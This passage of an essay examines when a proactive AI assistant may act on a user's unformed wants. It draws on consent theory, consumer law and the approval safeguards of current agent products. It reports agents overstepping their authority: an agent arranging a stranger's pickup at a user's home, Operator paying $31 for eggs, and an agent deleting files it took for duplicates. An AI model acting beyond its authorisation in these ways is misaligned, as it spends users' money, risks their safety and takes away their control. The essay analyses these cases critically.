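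For household goods, by contrast, more people approved of automatic buying than would have enrolled. But Sunstein's comment on these two figures doesn't match them, so either the comment or the figures may be wrong, and we shouldn't conclude much from the figures.

People may have become more relaxed since 2014. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent in about six weeks (Shao, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, 2026). By the end of November, 5.2 million were using it every day (The Media Leader, *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?*, 2026). But Muse asks for approval before it buys anything, so its popularity doesn't show that people would accept purchases they hadn't approved.

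There is some sign that they wouldn't. When Anthropic announced that Claude could send email through Gmail, and that users could decide when it needed their approval, many people replied with worries, according to TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*. But people who reply to announcements aren't typical users. It would be more useful to repeat Sunstein's survey with people who have used one of these assistants for a few months.

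### Whether "she would have agreed" is enough

Mara gives *actual consent* if the assistant asks about a trial place next Tuesday and she says yes. She gives *standing consent* if she agrees in advance to a kind of action, for example by telling the assistant to reorder coffee whenever it costs less than £10. People appeal to *hypothetical consent* when she has agreed to nothing but would have agreed if asked.

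Standing consent saves trouble, but people don't always foresee what they are agreeing to. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which a Muse user called Matt Robb had the agent handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. The agent negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb didn't realise that anyone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on ones he had already given. The second possibility is hardly more reassuring, because although Robb wanted to sell the item and may have ticked the right box, he had not knowingly invited a stranger to his home.

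The case for anticipation conflates the prediction that Mara would want to sing with the prediction that she would agree to the assistant arranging it. A man may want to propose to his girlfriend and still be furious with a friend who does it for him. Similarly, Mara might love the idea of joining a choir but dislike finding that the assistant had written to one on her behalf.

Mara can also consent to an action without having the want it serves. Suppose she tells her assistant, "Once a month, spend up to £20 on something I wouldn't have thought of." It can then buy her a ticket to a puppet opera, although she has never wanted to see one. Sunstein points out that it can be paternalistic to make people choose when they would rather not. That seems right here, since an assistant that refused to surprise Mara after she had asked for surprises would not be respecting her authority.

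The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2017 that hypothetical consent matters for one part of autonomy, *non-alienation*, which is living in line with one's own deep commitments, but not for another, *sovereignty*, which is having the final say. Suppose a surgeon learns that an unconscious patient belongs to a religion that forbids blood transfusions. She would refuse one, and that matters even if she never told anybody, because a transfusion would go against what she has built her life around. But if she were awake, the surgeon would have to ask her, because a correct guess about her answer wouldn't give her the final say.

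On Enoch's view, then, the assistant can't use hypothetical consent to show that it has left the final say with Mara. Such consent might still show that the choir fits her commitments. If she would agree to coffee, that is because she wants coffee now. If she would agree to the choir for the company, her present want for company gives the booking some support. But if singing would be a new end for her, she has no commitment yet that would explain why she would agree.

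When the user hasn't formed the want, "she would have agreed" is incomplete without an "if" clause, just as "she would want to sing" is. Perhaps she would have agreed if a colleague had invited her, or if the assistant had caught her on a lonely evening. Her imagined answer means little unless we also imagine that she knows what the choir is, when it meets and what it costs. If the assistant has a message ready that explains this, it might as well send it and get her real answer.

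Surprise presents differ from an assistant's unrequested purchases, even though nobody asks for presents either and hardly anybody objects to them. People buy presents with their own money, and the recipient can leave them in a drawer. A husband who books a table without asking usually shares the bill, has to sit through the meal too, and faces complaints if he chose badly. An assistant that pays for the choir gives up nothing itself, but it uses Mara's money and takes up her Tuesdays.

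### Goods that nobody ordered

Courts and legislatures have long dealt with a version of this problem. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man wrote to his nephew offering £30 15s for a horse and said he would consider it his if he heard nothing more. The nephew meant to sell and told an auctioneer to keep the horse out of an auction, but he didn't reply to his uncle. The auctioneer sold the horse by mistake, and the uncle sued him and lost. The uncle had correctly predicted what his nephew wanted, but the court held that the nephew's silence did not complete the sale, because the uncle had no right to make him write back to avoid one.

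Modern consumer law applies the same idea to goods. In the United States, a 1970 federal law lets people keep merchandise mailed to them without their "prior expressed request or consent" as a gift, and the sender may not bill them. Under a 2011 European Union directive, consumers don't have to pay for goods, services or digital content they didn't request, and their silence doesn't count as consent. An earlier directive bans traders from demanding that people pay for such products, return them or look after them.

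Without these rules, a company could post things to thousands of people and profit from everyone who forgot to return them or felt awkward about doing so. The rules put the burden on the sender, however well it guesses, so Sunstein's 99 percent accurate bookseller would need its customers to enrol first. In 2013 Amazon patented a method for shipping goods towards customers before they ordered. It suggested in the patent that it might sometimes let a customer keep an unwanted parcel as a gift to build goodwill, but the law would already have entitled the customer to keep any parcel delivered without an order.

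Buying a product doesn't mean ordering everything that comes with it. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice considered SIM cards that Wind and Vodafone had sold in Italy with voicemail and internet services already switched on. Customers paid for these services unless they turned them off. The court held that customers had not freely chosen the services if nobody had told them about the charges or that the services were on. By the same reasoning, someone who signs up for an assistant has not ordered whatever its default settings allow it to buy.

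The law accepts standing consent if people know what they have agreed to. Under an American rule from 1973, a book club may send its members each month's selection unless they decline it. But the club must explain the plan before they join, tell them each time what is coming, and give them at least ten days to refuse.

These laws mostly restrain sellers, and Mara's assistant is not a seller. If it enrols her in the choir, the choir has received an order from software acting in her name, so it has not sent her anything unrequested. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract for someone even if no human reviewed what it did. Whether Mara had to pay would probably depend on the authority she had given the assistant. Consumers in the EU can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but not from leisure services on fixed dates,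 and British law has the same exception. Ten Tuesday rehearsals may well fall under it, so Mara might have no right to cancel.

### What Muse, Dots and Duet ask before acting

Current products are more cautious, at least about money, than the case for anticipation would allow. Muse needs approval for each purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Users can let it read their email without letting it send any. One payment option, through the payments company Stripe, gives Muse a virtual card limited to the purchase the user approved. This is safer than an instruction to the model, because the card enforces the limit even if the model misunderstands.

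*Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Duet asks before it makes a payment, deletes information or sends a message that may be sensitive. The request shows what Duet proposes to do and who will receive what. Users must approve each payment separately. Duet may not trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves. An automated check outside the model doing the task assesses whether each action fits what the user intended.

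A dot normally waits for approval too, but OpenAI lets users decide more of what it may do by itself. The company has reason to be careful. In February 2025, according to AARP, its earlier agent, Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist who had asked it to find cheap ones. Fowler wanted eggs, but that didn't mean he had authorised every way of getting them. Operator's successor asked for permission before making a purchase or sending an email.

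An assistant should not ask about everything, because people stop reading requests when they get too many. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" and admits that it leads people to approve requests without thinking. Someone who has approved forty coffee orders and calendar changes this month may approve a term's fees just as quickly. Frequent requests about small, familiar things therefore make approval a weaker safeguard for important ones. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes settings that let users always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. They might always let Claude read their calendar, for example, but have it ask before it sends an invitation.

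### What developers tell their models

The approval screens cover only the actions a company anticipated. For other actions, an assistant depends on its training. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents describing how they want their models to behave.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. The most basic is faithfulness to human intent, and another is human agency. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, and regards an instruction as normally the best evidence of that. This could allow a dot to act on other evidence, such as a year of Mara's mail. A 2025 version of the Model Spec was more specific about long tasks. It required a model to stay within a scope agreed with the user, including limits on cost and side effects.

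In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to consider the goals behind a request, not just its literal wording, and to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. Anthropic says a good professional stays within what people have asked and authorised them to do. Claude may suggest another way to reach someone's goal, but should not do something different unless they ask for it. When Claude is working alone, Anthropic wants it to look for ways to ask a human a question or keep its choices reversible, and says the best time to pause is just before an action that could do lasting damage.

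So both companies want their models to understand more than the words of an instruction, but Anthropic distinguishes more firmly between understanding a goal and acting on it. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* shows why this distinction is needed. In its example, a person asks an agent to organise their files, and it deletes what it takes to be duplicates. The agent correctly understood that the person wanted tidier files, but it still did something they might never have agreed to.

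Looking for the goal behind an instruction works best when there is an instruction. Fowler's request showed that he wanted to save money, so a better agent could have worked out that he wouldn't pay $31. Mara has not asked for anything to do with singing. A model that looks for the deeper goal will find something like "enjoy life in a new city", which is too broad to rule anything out. (Duet might never get that far, since Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, reports that Anthropic designed it around work and that it treats personal errands as less urgent.)

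### When somebody else pays for the suggestion

Mara's permission is worth less if she doesn't know who benefits from what she agrees to. Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at Cambridge, warn of an *intention economy*, in which AI assistants forecast and influence what people intend to do, and companies buy and sell those intentions. Chaudhary thinks the next step for companies that already sell our attention is to "sell our desires before we have even fully comprehended what they are". In an example reported by the University of Cambridge, an assistant asks its user, "You mentioned feeling overworked, shall I book you that movie ticket we'd talked about?" A bidding network could have decided that the assistant would suggest a film rather than an early night.

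Chaudhary and Penn accept that this market is still only an aspiration, and some of their evidence for even that is weak. They cite OpenAI's 2023 request for data that expresses human intention, and Apple's App Intents tools, which connect apps to Siri and can predict what a user may do next. But any assistant has to work out what people intend, even to set an alarm, so an interest in intentions doesn't show that a company plans to sell them. The companies' incentives are better evidence. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and in 2025 it announced that in most countries it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see. OpenAI now sells advertising too.

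OpenAI and Anthropic have made some promises about this, though not in answer to Chaudhary and Penn. OpenAI said in January 2026 that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. Anthropic said the following month that it would keep Claude free of advertising, and that the user, not an advertiser, should initiate any dealings Claude has with shops.

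A promise about answers protects people who ask questions. Mara hasn't asked one, so her concern is why the assistant brought up a choir at all. Everything it wrote about the choir could be accurate and unpaid for, but a singing school could still have paid for it to suggest singing instead of badminton. For a proactive assistant, the promise has to cover which suggestions it makes and when. Anthropic's principle that the user should start things is stricter, but it is hard to apply to a product meant to start things for her.

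Commissions create the same problem without any advertisement. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, shops paid it a fee on each sale. OpenAI said that products available this way got no preference in the results. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked the shops partly by whether they offered the feature. That may have been for convenience, as OpenAI said, but those were also the shops that paid it fees.

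Human agents face stricter rules. Under American common law, someone who buys or sells for a client may not take a payment from the other side without the client's consent. The case for this rule is even stronger when a want is unformed. If Mara asks for coffee and the assistant picks an expensive brand because it pays a commission, she can compare the price with that of the coffee she usually buys. But if the assistant picks singing because a school pays for new students, she has nothing to compare it with, since she wasn't looking for a hobby.

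Telling Mara about the payment would not help much. In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels barely reduced the share of readers who took the book the chatbot was promoting. A company that wants Mara's permission to be meaningful should therefore take no money for suggesting things she hasn't asked about. Charging her a subscription would remove the commission, but the company would still want her to feel each month that the assistant had done something for her.

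### Ranking Mara's four options

Assume that nobody is paying for the suggestion. We can then rank what the assistant might do by its cost to Mara, by how easily she could undo it, and by how much effort she would need to refuse:

| What the assistant does | Cost if she isn't interested | How easily she can undo it | What she must do to refuse | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Nothing she would notice | It can speak up next week | Nothing | None |
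| Mentions the choir | A few seconds | She can't unhear it, but she can ignore it | Nothing | General permission to make suggestions |
| Reserves a free trial place | An evening, or the bother of cancelling | Easily, until shortly before the rehearsal | Notice the booking and cancel it | A yes to this booking, or standing consent to bookings like it |
| Pays for a term | £90 | Perhaps not at all | Ask for a refund and hope | A yes to this payment |

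The largest step is from mentioning the choir to reserving a place, even though the place is free. Mara can ignore a mention and carry on as before, but once the assistant reserves a place, she has an appointment unless she cancels it. The assistant has then done to her what the uncle tried to do to his nephew.

The assistant could avoid most of this by making a reservation that lapses unless Mara confirms it. Suppose the choir has one trial place left and she is on a plane until evening. The assistant could ask the choir to hold the place until noon tomorrow, then tell Mara when she lands. General permission to prepare things for her might reasonably cover that, provided the choir knows the hold is provisional and the assistant doesn't place holds all over the city.

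Mentioning a possibility needs the least permission, and Mara probably gave it when she chose an assistant that acts unprompted. She should be able to withdraw that permission, either entirely or for one subject. The assistant should keep honoring her refusal, because ignoring a suggestion about the choir every Sunday would become a chore.

The assistant needs her agreement to that particular payment before it pays for the term. Even a generous budget for surprises would not really cover it. If she had set aside £100 for things she wouldn't have thought of, she would have authorised the assistant to spend the money, but hardly to commit ten of her Tuesdays.

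The ranking depends on the want as well as the action. If Mara has given standing consent, the assistant can spend £6 on coffee without intruding on her at all. But if she has secretly wanted to sing for years, a well-meant message about choirs could embarrass her badly by appearing on her screen during a meeting, even though it costs nothing to send.
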